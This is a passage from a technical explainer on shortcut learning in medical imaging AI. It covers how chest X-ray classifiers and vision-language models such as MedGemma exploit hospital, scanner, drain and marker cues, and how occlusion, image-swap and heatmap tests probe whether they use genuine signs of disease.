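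A real model would probably use both the scanner and what it detects in the lungs. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as common in diseased patients as in healthy ones, whichever scanner took the image. By Bayes' rule, a patient with this shadow has an 81% chance of disease if the image came from A and a 24% chance if it came from B. Both figures are correct for this hospital but become wrong when the model moves to one with a different mix of patients, where the same shadow may indicate the same chance of disease on both machines.

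### Recognising the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a real case very similar to this example, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana University's network. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH test images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

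The researchers then trained convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image classifiers of the time, which do not process text. The table gives the CNNs' AUROCs for pneumonia.

| Training images | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Mount Sinai only | NIH only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

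Most of the increase to 0.931 came from the joint network ranking one hospital's patients above the other's, rather than from having more data. Compared with the network trained on Mount Sinai alone, the joint network scored only 0.003 higher within Mount Sinai and 0.016 higher within NIH. It had the best score at Indiana, so pooling the data may have improved its detection of pneumonia. But the Indiana images include only 39 with pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

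The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied only the pneumonia rate at each hospital. They built five data sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai, 10,000 from NIH, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, its score rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 at Indiana. With the imbalance reversed, it scored 0.849 at the two hospitals and 0.683 at Indiana.

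A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Metal side markers in the corners were strong clues, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Models can learn these cues even when all the images come from one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and the emergency images had inverted colours and distinctive text. The researchers noticed these differences only when they looked through the images afterwards. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with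 32.8% in the emergency department.

Shrinking images may also make a model rely more on such cues. Zech and colleagues reduced every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, and they suggest that losing fine detail can make a network depend more on confounding features. The thin edge of a collapsed lung could disappear at that size while a side marker stays visible. MedGemma uses 896 by 896 images, which have 16 times as many pixels. This should help with fine signs, but it also preserves more of the scanner's noise.

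### Signs of treatment

A visible treatment can reveal a diagnosis that a doctor has already made. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined an existing CNN for the NIH-CXR14 collection. A radiologist reviewed the CNN's mistakes and found that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. Oakden-Rayner, himself a radiologist, then recorded whether each pneumothorax image in the test set showed a drain. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUROC of 0.87 hid the poor result on untreated patients, whose condition can be life-threatening.

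Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, but this number is doubtful. If all three AUROCs use the same images without pneumothorax, the overall AUROC must be the weighted average of the other two, which would be 0.91 rather than the reported 0.87. A share of about 60% would produce 0.87, and the share was 63% in the NIH-CXR14 test images that Pedersen and colleagues used. The gap between the AUROCs with a drain (0.94) and without one (0.77) doesn't depend on this share.

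A more serious weakness is that patients with drains may differ in other ways. For instance, their lungs may have collapsed further, making the pneumothorax easier to detect even without the tube. Later work reduces this doubt. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* reports that performance on both CheXpert and NIH-CXR14 fell when the researchers excluded images with drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a known gap between men and women in pneumothorax detection on CheXpert. The gap was statistically significant when drains occurred at their natural rate in each sex, but not after the researchers balanced them. A small gap could remain despite the non-significant result, but changing the data in this way provides better evidence than comparing two groups of patients.

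Errors in the labels can make the drain even more useful to a model. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work by Oakden-Rayner that found positive labels on images taken after treatment. Once the lung has re-expanded, the drain may be the only visible feature that predicts such a label. To guard against these errors, the study repeated its main test on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax.

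Ink on the skin causes similar errors. In 2019 Winkler and colleagues studied a CNN that distinguishes harmless moles from melanomas. According to *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, the network rated several benign moles as more suspicious when skin markings were next to them. Its specificity, the share of benign moles it classified correctly, fell significantly. This is probably because doctors draw on the skin around lesions they plan to remove, so ink appears more often near suspicious lesions in the training images.

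The melanoma study kept images with surgical markings. Its researchers expected the markings to cause less trouble because every lesion in their data needed removal and none was benign. This is reasonable, since a mark that appears equally often in both classes can't help a model tell them apart. But they acknowledge that doctors might outline thick, more suspicious melanomas more often, in which case the markings could help a model tell the classes apart.

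### Healthy and diseased images from different sources

In the two-scanner example, both machines examined some diseased and some healthy patients. If every diseased image came from scanner A and every healthy one from scanner B, a model that detects only the scanner would have a perfect AUROC of 1. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers assembled their training data this way.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) tested what CNNs learn from such data. Their first data set combined 408 COVID-19 images, taken from figures in publications and other online sources, with 112,120 NIH images of people without COVID-19. Their second combined 1,596 COVID-19 images with 96,270 PadChest images from the same region of Spain. The NIH and PadChest images all predate the pandemic, so the COVID-19 images may have been taken with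 different equipment.

The networks had AUROCs above 0.99 on new images from their own data set, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other data set. Using images from a single region had not prevented the problem. DeGrave and colleagues also checked other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks did no better on the other data set, and the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

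The researchers then edited individual images. In one test, they swapped the side markers between a COVID-19-positive X-ray and a negative one. The network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to roughly even. For the positive image, they fell from about 22,000 to 1 to about 79 to 1, so the network would still have classified it as positive. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four changed the negative image's result as much as the marker had, and none did so for the positive image. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the odds of COVID-19. These edits show that markers and posture can change the network's output, but the researchers edited too few images to show how often these features determine it.

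Testing a model at a new hospital doesn't reveal every shortcut, because some cues exist everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, which they did with AUROCs of at least 0.949 on both data sets. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both data sets, a shortcut based on sex would raise the score on both. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their COVID-19 networks' performance came from signs of disease. About half of that performance disappeared on the other data set, but they didn't measure how much of the remainder came from shared cues.

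### Beer and refried beans

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed that a network can score above chance even when the label has no plausible connection to the image. Using more than 25,000 knee X-rays from a US osteoarthritis study, they trained networks to predict whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans. The networks reached AUROCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*.

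According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, researchers don't think that knees show what people eat and drink, but they also don't think a network predicted this from knee X-rays by chance. Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, lists differences in X-ray equipment and markers from clinical sites among the likely cues. Diets vary by region, so a network that recognises the clinic can predict a diet better than chance. Age, sex and body weight could also contribute, since they affect both knees and drinking habits. The network could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken, and attempts to remove the cues had little success.

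The networks could predict diet from knee images because the images contained indirect information about it, through the clinic and the patient. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites this as a task that should have been impossible for a model with any real understanding, but the problem lies in how the score might be interpreted. It would be a mistake to treat it as evidence about knees.

### What changes when reports supervise the training

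All these networks learned from labels, usually a yes or no for each disease. A contrastive VLM learns from whole reports, which also describe tubes, the patient's position, the type of view and comparisons with earlier images. It is trained to match reports to their images, as with the sigmoid loss described earlier, so any visible feature that helps with the matching is useful.

We can calculate how much a cue such as a chest tube lowers CLIP's softmax loss. If a model can't tell the 32 reports in a batch apart, its loss for each image is ln 32, or 3.47. Suppose that 8 of the 32 patients have a chest tube, that their reports mention it, and that the model can match images to reports only by the tube. Each image with a tube then has 8 equally likely reports and each of the others has 24, so the average loss falls to 2.90.

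Suppose that 6 of the 8 patients with a tube have a pneumothorax, and so do 2 of the other 24. If the model learned to recognise only the pneumothorax, the loss would also fall to 2.90, because it too splits the batch into 8 and 24. If the model already recognises the tube, learning to recognise the pneumothorax as well lowers the loss further, to 2.55. Learning the sign of disease therefore lowers the loss by 0.56 if the model learns it first, but by only 0.36 if it learns it after the tube. A tube is a bright line that is often easier to detect than the faint edge of a lung, so a model could well learn to recognise the tube first.

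A model can learn a cue that the report never mentions. Radiologists at one hospital might write "no acute cardiopulmonary process" where those at another write "the lungs are clear". If the text encoder can infer the hospital from such phrasing and the image encoder can infer it from noise or markers, the model can rule out all reports from the wrong hospital. With 16 patients from each of two hospitals, this would lower the loss from 3.47 to 2.77, more than the tube does. The same could happen with departments, or with radiologists who work on different machines. This follows from the loss function, but only experiments can show how much of it occurs in a model such as MedSigLIP.

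Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, tested the mechanism on everyday photographs. They placed a number on each photograph and added the same number to its captions, so that a model could match photographs to captions using the number alone. They scored the models out of 600 on how well they retrieved the right caption for a photograph and the right photograph for a caption.

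| Model and photographs | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers, tested without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 |

When the numbers were present in the test, both models scored a perfect 600. VSE++, a small model that the researchers trained from scratch, had learned almost nothing except the numbers. CLIP had general training beforehand but still ended up worse than before it was trained with the numbers. CLIP's results on Flickr30k varied widely between training runs, so that figure is only approximate.

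The control experiments matter most for medicine. When the researchers put numbers only on the photographs or only in the captions, performance hardly changed. Using the same number for every pair didn't affect CLIP either. The more distinct numbers there were, the more the models relied on them. So a cue helps with matching if it varies from image to image and the text contains corresponding information. However, the numbers identified each pair uniquely, which no tube or hospital does. The losses in the table are therefore an extreme case and don't predict what happens in a medical model.

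### The case that text weakens shortcuts

Training on reports might filter out some spurious cues if a contrastive model ignores image features that have no counterpart in the text. Palepu and Beam (2022) tested this idea on chest X-rays in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML.

Researchers assigned a symbol to each of five findings, such as an enlarged heart, and stamped the symbols on MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays. About 81% of the training images carried the symbols for findings the patient had, 9% carried the symbols for findings the patient didn't have, and 10% carried none. The reports never mentioned the symbols. They trained an ordinary CNN on the labels and a CLIP-style model on the reports, using the same type of image network for both.

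They then trained both models further on clean images, using 1% of CheXpert's training set. They tested the models on 234 CheXpert images in three versions: without symbols, with each symbol on images of patients who had the finding, and with each symbol on images of patients who didn't. The table shows the average AUROC over the five findings for models trained with symbols.

| Model | No symbols | Symbols on diseased patients | Symbols on healthy patients |
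|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| CLIP-style, zero-shot | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| CNN after clean training | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| CLIP-style after clean training | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

An AUROC near 0 means that the model relies on the symbol and so ranks almost all patients with the disease below those without it. After clean training, the CNN still did this, while the CLIP-style model usually ranked patients correctly despite the misleading symbols. Palepu and Beam attribute the difference to the reports, which give the image network more to learn from than five yes-or-no labels do. They say that text supervision helps but does not completely solve the problem.

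The zero-shot row supports a less optimistic reading, because before any clean training the CLIP-style model had an AUROC of 0.165 with misleading symbols, far worse than guessing. It had learned the symbols even though no report mentioned them. This is consistent with Bleeker's experiment, where the numbers were placed only on photographs and had no connection with the captions. These symbols predicted the diagnosis, which the reports do mention. A feature can therefore help a model match images to reports if it is correlated with anything in the report.

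The comparison after clean training also isn't quite fair. The CNN kept its final layer, which had already learned to turn symbols into diagnoses, while the CLIP-style model got a new one trained only on clean images. Some of the CLIP-style model's advantage may come from that new layer rather than from the reports. Giving the CNN a new layer would have tested this. The CLIP-style model also had an extra training goal of producing similar vectors for two altered versions of the same X-ray, which could have affected its response to the symbols.

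Greater robustness also came with lower performance. Palepu and Beam write that the CLIP-style models performed about as well as the CNNs, or slightly better, when neither had seen symbols in training. But in their appendix, the average AUROC is 0.812 for the CLIP-style model and 0.867 for the CNN after further training. Most of the difference comes from atelectasis (collapse of part of the lung), where the scores are 0.642 and 0.844.

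The experiment therefore supports only the claim that an image network trained on reports can stop using an artificial cue more quickly when it gets clean data. It doesn't show that the same is true of chest tubes, which real reports often mention. Clean data are also harder to obtain for tubes than for stamped symbols, because a hospital can't supply images of the same treated patients without their treatment.

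### What the language model can add

The CLIP-style model in this experiment did not generate text. In a generative VLM such as MedGemma, a cue can affect the answer through both the image encoder and the language model. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that shortcuts in a pre-trained model's internal vectors can spread to the many tasks that use those vectors. The language model can then combine such a shortcut with associations it learned from reports.

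Suppose MedGemma has written "left chest tube in place" and the image features are unclear about the lung. In a radiologist's report, the next sentence would often say either that some pneumothorax remains or that it has resolved. The language model has learned to give both continuations a high probability, so it needs the image features to choose correctly between them. If those features are too weak, the model will tend to produce the wording that was more common in the training reports. Similarly, if the model mistakes a monitoring wire for a chest tube, it may go on to describe a pneumothorax that fits the tube.

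This account is an inference from how the models generate text, not an experimental result.

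## How can one tell whether a model uses a cue?

Researchers can make three claims about a model and a cue such as a chest drain. The weakest is that the model's internal vectors contain information about the drain. A stronger claim is that the model performs differently on images with a drain than on images without one. The strongest is that changing only the drain changes the model's answer. Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't establish a stronger one, so each claim needs its own test.

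### Reading the cue from the vectors

To find out whether vectors contain information about drains, researchers train a linear probe to tell X-rays with drains from those without. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, like the classifiers that Takeda and Sakai used to compare encoders. A high AUROC means that the vectors contain information about the drain, or about something that usually accompanies it, such as a portable X-ray machine.

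Suppose an encoder describes each X-ray with only two numbers. The first, e, measures how clearly the edge of a collapsed lung is visible, and the second, d, is 1 if there is a drain and 0 if there isn't. Model A calculates its pneumothorax score as 2e, and model B as 2e + 3d. A probe detects drains perfectly in both models because both receive d. Erasing the drain from an X-ray with e = 0.5 leaves model A's score at 1 but lowers model B's from 4 to 1. This shows that only model B uses the drain, which a probe on the two numbers couldn't reveal because they are the same for both models.

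MedGemma 1 and 1.5 use the same encoder, so a probe on its vectors gives the same result for both models, even though their answers differ.

A poor probe result isn't conclusive either, because a language model can extract information that a weighted sum can't. Probing each layer shows where in a network the information becomes readable, but not whether the answer depends on it.

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a method that ranks visual concepts by their role in a model's response. When the researchers prompted a model to separate normal from abnormal CheXpert images, one of the top concepts was "wiring". The images that activated it most showed pacemaker wires and electrocardiogram leads. The researchers call this an obvious shortcut. That seems too strong for this prompt, since an X-ray with a pacemaker could reasonably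 be described as abnormal. Wiring would be a clearer shortcut if the prompt asked about a particular disease and removing the wires changed the answer.

### Comparing patients with and without the cue

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared subgroups and found that a network detected pneumothorax better in patients with drains. Such a gap can arise just because patients with drains have larger pneumothoraces. For example, a hypothetical model that detects 95% of large pneumothoraces and 60% of small ones could have a detection rate up to 35 percentage points higher in patients with drains, even if the drain had no effect on its answers.

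| | Large pneumothoraces detected | Small pneumothoraces detected | All detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with a drain | 76 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 88% |
| 100 patients without a drain | 19 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 67% |

The 21-point gap comes entirely from the mix of cases. It disappears if researchers compare patients whose pneumothoraces are the same size. But they can match patients only on recorded features, and hospital archives rarely record pneumothorax size in a usable form.

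Differences between patients can also hide a shortcut. If patients with drains were so ill that their X-rays were blurred, a model might do as well on them as on other patients only by using the drain. Its scores for the two groups would then be equal even though it used the cue.

### Changing only the cue

An intervention avoids this problem by comparing a model's answers to an image and to an altered copy of it, as DeGrave and colleagues did by swapping markers. They also swapped random patches as a control, which such tests need because an edit can change an answer simply by disturbing the image.

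A drain is harder to edit out of an X-ray than a marker, because the edit may alter the lung behind it. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a model that makes synthetic changes to chest X-rays to identify shortcuts. Its edits can look more natural than painting over part of an image, but researchers then have to check that the model changed only what they intended.

Removing a cue from an image without changing anything else can still fail to reveal that a model relies on that cue. Suppose an X-ray shows both a lung edge and a drain, and the model reports a pneumothorax. The table shows whether four simple models would still report a pneumothorax after researchers covered the lung edge, the drain, or both.

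| What the model uses | Lung edge covered | Drain covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung edge only | No | Yes | No |
| Drain only | Yes | No | No |
| Either is enough | Yes | Yes | No |
| Text prior only | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If researchers covered only the drain, a model that treats either the drain or the lung edge as enough evidence of a pneumothorax would look sound. Yet it would report a pneumothorax in a patient who has a drain but whose lung has re-expanded. If they covered only the lung edge, they couldn't tell a model that uses the drain from one that ignores the image. Researchers therefore need more than one version of an image to identify how a model uses these features.

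### Covering the signs of disease

Most published occlusion tests hide the disease rather than the cue, partly because radiologists have already drawn boxes around many findings. In *SHOVIR*, Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to models that write chest X-ray reports. They used two datasets with marked locations, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest-GR, and gave every box a CheXpert label, such as "pneumothorax". They then compared each model's reports on the original images with its reports on copies with particular regions covered.

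The comparison identifies two kinds of failure. A "direct shortcut" occurs when a model still reports a finding after the researchers cover the evidence for it. For example, it might report a pneumothorax in an X-ray with a black box over the collapsed part of the lung. A "contextual shortcut" occurs when a model stops reporting a finding after the researchers cover other diseases, even though the finding is still visible.

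Diseases that often occur together can produce both direct and contextual shortcuts. Page (2026), in *AI system curbs hallucinations in automated chest X-ray reports*, gives the example of an enlarged heart and pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), which frequently appear together in heart failure. A model may therefore predict edema whenever it detects an enlarged heart. If researchers cover the lungs, such a model still reports edema, which indicates a direct shortcut. If they cover the heart, it may stop reporting edema that is plainly visible, which indicates a contextual shortcut.

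Ruffini and colleagues tested eight VLMs and found that shortcut behaviour varied substantially between models and between the two collections. The models that wrote the best reports on clean images did not necessarily depend most on the right regions. A model can score well on its reports by writing findings that usually occur together.

However, a direct shortcut in this test can rely on a real sign of disease. For example, a large pneumothorax can push the heart to one side, and a model can report the pneumothorax from this shift, which remains visible when a box covers only the air. A contextual shortcut can also be reasonable, since an enlarged heart makes edema more likely and a radiologist would take it into account. The shortcut becomes a clear error when the edema is obvious without that context.

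The size of the covered area also affects the result. *CheXthought* (2026) blacked out the whole anatomical region relevant to each disease in 300 CheXpert Plus X-rays and measured the persistence rate, the share of cases in which a model still reports the finding. Covering a whole region leaves less genuine evidence than covering a tight box, but it also makes the image less like an ordinary X-ray.

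A persistence rate is easier to interpret alongside the model's false-positive rate. If a model still reports pneumothorax in 40% of covered images but in only 2% of healthy patients, something in the covered images is prompting the answer. If the rate in healthy patients is 38%, the persistence rate mostly reflects a general tendency to report pneumothorax.

### Are covered images a fair test?

The main objection to occlusion tests is that a model's answer may change because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because the evidence is gone, since no training image has a black rectangle over the lung. In chest X-rays, air also appears dark. A black box over a collapsed lung hides the lung's edge but could resemble trapped air, so a model that still reports a pneumothorax may be responding to the box.

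One control is to cover an irrelevant part of the same image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used this control in their audit of nine systems, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. Suppose covering the disease changes 50% of a model's answers and covering a similar area elsewhere changes 30%. Only the 20-point difference is evidence that the model uses the diseased area. The control works best when both covers alter the image by a similar amount, because a black box changes a dark corner much less than it changes the bright heart.

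Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced the X-ray with one from another patient who had the same label. This avoids the objection, because both images are real. If the question is whether the patient has a pneumothorax, the right answer stays the same. A model that changes its answer is responding to some other difference between the images, such as the scanner, a tube or the size of the pneumothorax. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have recognised the disease in both images or ignored both, so this test is useful only alongside the masks. The researchers warn that a model relying on what it associates with a finding's name can score as well on standard tests as one that uses the scan.

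Another approach removes image tokens instead of blacking out pixels, so the encoder processes the unaltered image. Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout, in *Do Clinical VLMs Need Dense Visual Tokens?*, built their own version of LLaVA-Rad, a report-writing VLM, and selected, removed or randomly sampled image tokens before they reached the language model. But the encoder has already mixed information between patches by then, so removing a region's tokens doesn't remove everything the model has extracted from that region. A short or incomplete set of tokens may also differ from what the language model was trained on.

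These controls only partly answer the objection. They can show that a particular region matters more than an arbitrary one, but none produces the ideal comparison, an X-ray of the same patient without the disease.

### Swapping the whole image

Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, tested how answers to medical questions change when the image changes but the question stays the same. They compared the real image with four replacements:

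- a uniform grey image
- a shuffled image, made by cutting the original into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and rearranging them at random
- no image at all
- a "hard negative", the image most similar to the original according to CLIP among those with a different correct answer

They also tested images with noise, blur, compression or 30% of the patches covered. From the answers, they calculated several measures.

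| Measure | How it is calculated |
|---|---|
| Visual Reliance Score (VRS) | Accuracy with the real image minus accuracy with the shuffled image |
| Blank Drop | Accuracy with the real image minus accuracy with the grey image |
| Image Sensitivity | Share of questions with the same answer for the real and shuffled images |
| Visual Benefit Rate | Share answered correctly with the real image and wrongly without an image |
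| Visual Hallucination Rate (VHR) | Share answered wrongly with the real image and correctly with the shuffled one |
| Hard-Negative Gap | Accuracy with the real image minus accuracy with the hard negative |

The name Image Sensitivity is confusing because a higher value means the model is less sensitive. Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, an account of earlier work with these measures, uses the same name for the share of answers that change.

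The main test used 400 questions, 100 from each of four medical collections. It compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose VLM, with three further-trained versions of it. One of these was the researchers' own version, CORAL, which they rewarded for changing its answer when a hard negative replaced the real image.

| Model | Real image | Grey | Shuffled | No image | Same answer after shuffling | VHR |
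|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% | 51.8% | 14.0% |
| Trained on text questions | 56.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% | 50.0% | 16.5% |
| Trained on image questions | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% | 60.3% | 13.3% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 50.8% | 69.8% | 6.0% |

Destroying the layout of the image lowered these models' accuracy by only 10 to 17 points. The model trained on image questions lost just 4 points when it received no image. This model did slightly better with an image in Zafar and colleagues' figures, although they describe it as doing best without one.

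Zafar and colleagues present CORAL's lower VHR as a sign of better grounding. This is doubtful, because a model that ignored the image would never change its answer, so its VHR would be 0%. CORAL kept the same answer after shuffling more often than any other model, which left fewer chances for the changes that VHR counts. They acknowledge that the 69.8% is an unfavourable result.

We can separate the helpful changes from the harmful ones by adding VRS and VHR. The sum is the share of questions that a model answered correctly with the real image but wrongly with the shuffled one, which was 26.8% for the original model and 22.5% for CORAL. VRS rose from 12.8 points for the original model to 16.5 for CORAL because the real image misled CORAL less often, even though it also helped less often. The rise in VRS wasn't statistically significant.

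The published Visual Benefit Rates also look wrong. For all four models, they equal accuracy with the real image minus accuracy with no image. Under the table's definition, this could happen only if no model ever answered a question correctly without the image and wrongly with it, which is implausible because shuffling the image corrected between 6% and 16.5% of answers. The published figures are probably net differences, which would understate how often the image helped.

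In a larger test with 500 questions per collection, replacing the image with its nearest neighbour in CLIP's vector space lowered scores by at most 6.5 points on medical questions but by 48 to 61 points on general ones. The images may explain part of this difference, because CLIP places two chest X-rays closer together than two holiday photographs, and the replacement may show the same disease. The rule for choosing hard negatives doesn't fully prevent this. As described, it requires the two images to have different answers, but those answers may belong to different questions. An X-ray labelled "no" for an enlarged heart could replace one labelled "yes" for pneumothorax, even if both show pneumothorax.

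Image swaps have a more basic limitation when testing for spurious cues. Replacing an X-ray with a grey image removes both the disease and the drain, so a high score shows that a model uses the image but not which part. Shuffling preserves much of the fine texture within each patch, so a model that recognises the scanner from its noise might give the same answer after shuffling. The test would then wrongly suggest that the model had relied on the text.

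### Heatmaps and average anatomy

A heatmap colours an image to show which areas supposedly influenced a model's answer. To make one for MedGemma, *PSF-Med* (2026) averages the attention weights from layers 10 to 20, which determine how strongly the model draws on each token. The 256 image tokens form a 16-by-16 grid, which is enlarged to the size of the X-ray. The paper then compares the 10% of the image with the highest weights to a box drawn by a radiologist.

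Suppose the highlighted area covers 26 squares of the grid, the box covers 13, and they overlap in 6. The coverage is 6/13, or 46% of the box, and the precision is 6/26, or 23% of the highlighted area. The 10% limit caps the coverage possible for large findings. If an enlarged heart fills 20% of an image, even a perfect heatmap can cover only half of it.

A model's heatmap may overlap well with radiologists' markings even if the model does very little. The heart is in roughly the same place in every chest X-ray, so a program that always highlighted that place would locate most enlarged hearts without processing the image. Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad tested for this in a study accepted at MICCAI 2026, a medical imaging conference. They compared heatmaps from MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5 with radiologists' markings.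 According to *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), a Russian-language article on the study, they used three public collections and an additional set of patients with pneumothorax.

MAIRA-2 had the best overlap, followed by MedGemma and then the two LLaVA models. But in typical cases, none of the models located disease more accurately than templates built from its average position. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma showed image-specific localisation only in atypical cases, where the finding differed clearly from the average. Those cases are the better test, because the template is wrong for them. Most cases are typical, so a model could still score well on an ordinary collection by highlighting the usual places.

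The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* reports that localisation became worse when the researchers removed diagnostic information. Syed Faizan, the study's principal investigator, suggests that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. That would fit the template result. A model given the words "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) can highlight the bottom of the lungs, where such fluid usually collects, without detecting any fluid.

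Two radiologists also judged the heatmaps for 124 cases and rated MedGemma's above MAIRA-2's, the reverse of the automatic ranking. The researchers think the radiologists may have preferred broader heatmaps because doctors also examine the area around an abnormality to judge its extent. That preference is reasonable for a display, but it isn't evidence that MedGemma used the right features, because a broad heatmap can include both a collapsed lung and the drain beside it.

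*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) gives a less favourable picture of MedGemma. On 637 PadChest images, only 3.7% of the model's attention fell inside the radiologist's box. The share was slightly higher for misplaced boxes, at 4.2% for shifted boxes and 4.8% to 5.2% for random ones. The 95% confidence interval for the true boxes runs from 3.1% to 4.4%, so the difference from the shifted boxes could be due to chance. The pattern was the same across nine groups of layers, so it is unlikely to result from choosing the wrong layers. Heatmaps from ordinary chest X-ray classifiers overlapped with the disease significantly more than chance, which shows that the radiologist's markings and the measures used can detect localisation when it exists.

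The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since attention near the average position of a disease can look good in one comparison and poor in another. Attention is also an imperfect guide to what a model uses, because a token from one corner of the image may contain information about the whole lung.

Anatomy also affects the results when researchers instead ask models to name a location. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4 did well on diseases with a fixed position but struggled with those that can appear anywhere. MedGemma did worst on every disease, although it improved after seeing a few examples.

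Heatmap accuracy also depends on the finding in ordinary classifiers. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports how often the peak of a heatmap fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined. On 520 CheXpert findings, the rate was 57.5% for DenseNet-121, a CNN, and 38.1% for ViT-B/16, a transformer. Radiologists asked to mark the most representative point placed it inside the outlined area for 88.8% of findings. In NIH images, DenseNet-121's rate was 96.4% for enlarged hearts, compared with 48.7% over all findings.

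If a model detects a disease from its visible signs, its heatmap should be more accurate when its diagnosis is right. This was true of DenseNet-121, whose heatmap peaked inside the outlined disease for 68.7% of the CheXpert findings it flagged and 54.1% of all marked findings. For ViT-B/16, the share was 15.1% for flagged findings and 36.8% for all marked findings. Either ViT-B/16 often used something other than the outlined disease or its heatmaps didn't show what it used, and one can't tell which from the heatmaps alone.

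Heatmaps can still suggest which cues to test. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 heatmaps from a chest X-ray model and gave 31 (26.7%) the lowest score, mostly because the attention was on pacemaker leads and other devices instead of the disease. The grading scale defined the lowest score as failing to locate the disease and focusing on hardware, which may have encouraged this description. Metal also stands out on an X-ray, and a model could attend to it without any effect on the diagnosis. Removing the leads from those 31 images would show whether they affected the diagnosis.

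Heatmaps are coarse, which limits this use. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) compares maps for Gemma 3 and MedGemma on three examples. MedGemma's maps were more accurate for aspiration, which affected large areas of both lungs. For a small nodule, all the models' maps covered much of the lung, and for a metal object they spread over much of the chest. On maps like these, a drain and the lung edge beside it would appear as a single patch.

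## Do chest drains and patient demographics affect the models' answers?

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a CNN detected pneumothorax better in patients with chest drains than in those without. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison for six contrastive VLMs: MedCLIP, CheXzero, MedImageInsight, CXR-CLIP, BioViL and BioViL-T. It also compared the models' performance by patients' age, sex and race.

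### Six models, with and without drains

The researchers scored each X-ray for pneumothorax by comparing its vector with the vectors of two texts, "Chest Pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings", and applying softmax to the two similarities. An X-ray with a drain but no pneumothorax fits neither text, and if the drain makes "Chest No Findings" a worse match, the pneumothorax score rises even in a model that doesn't associate drains with pneumothorax. Using "no pneumothorax" as the second text would reduce this problem.

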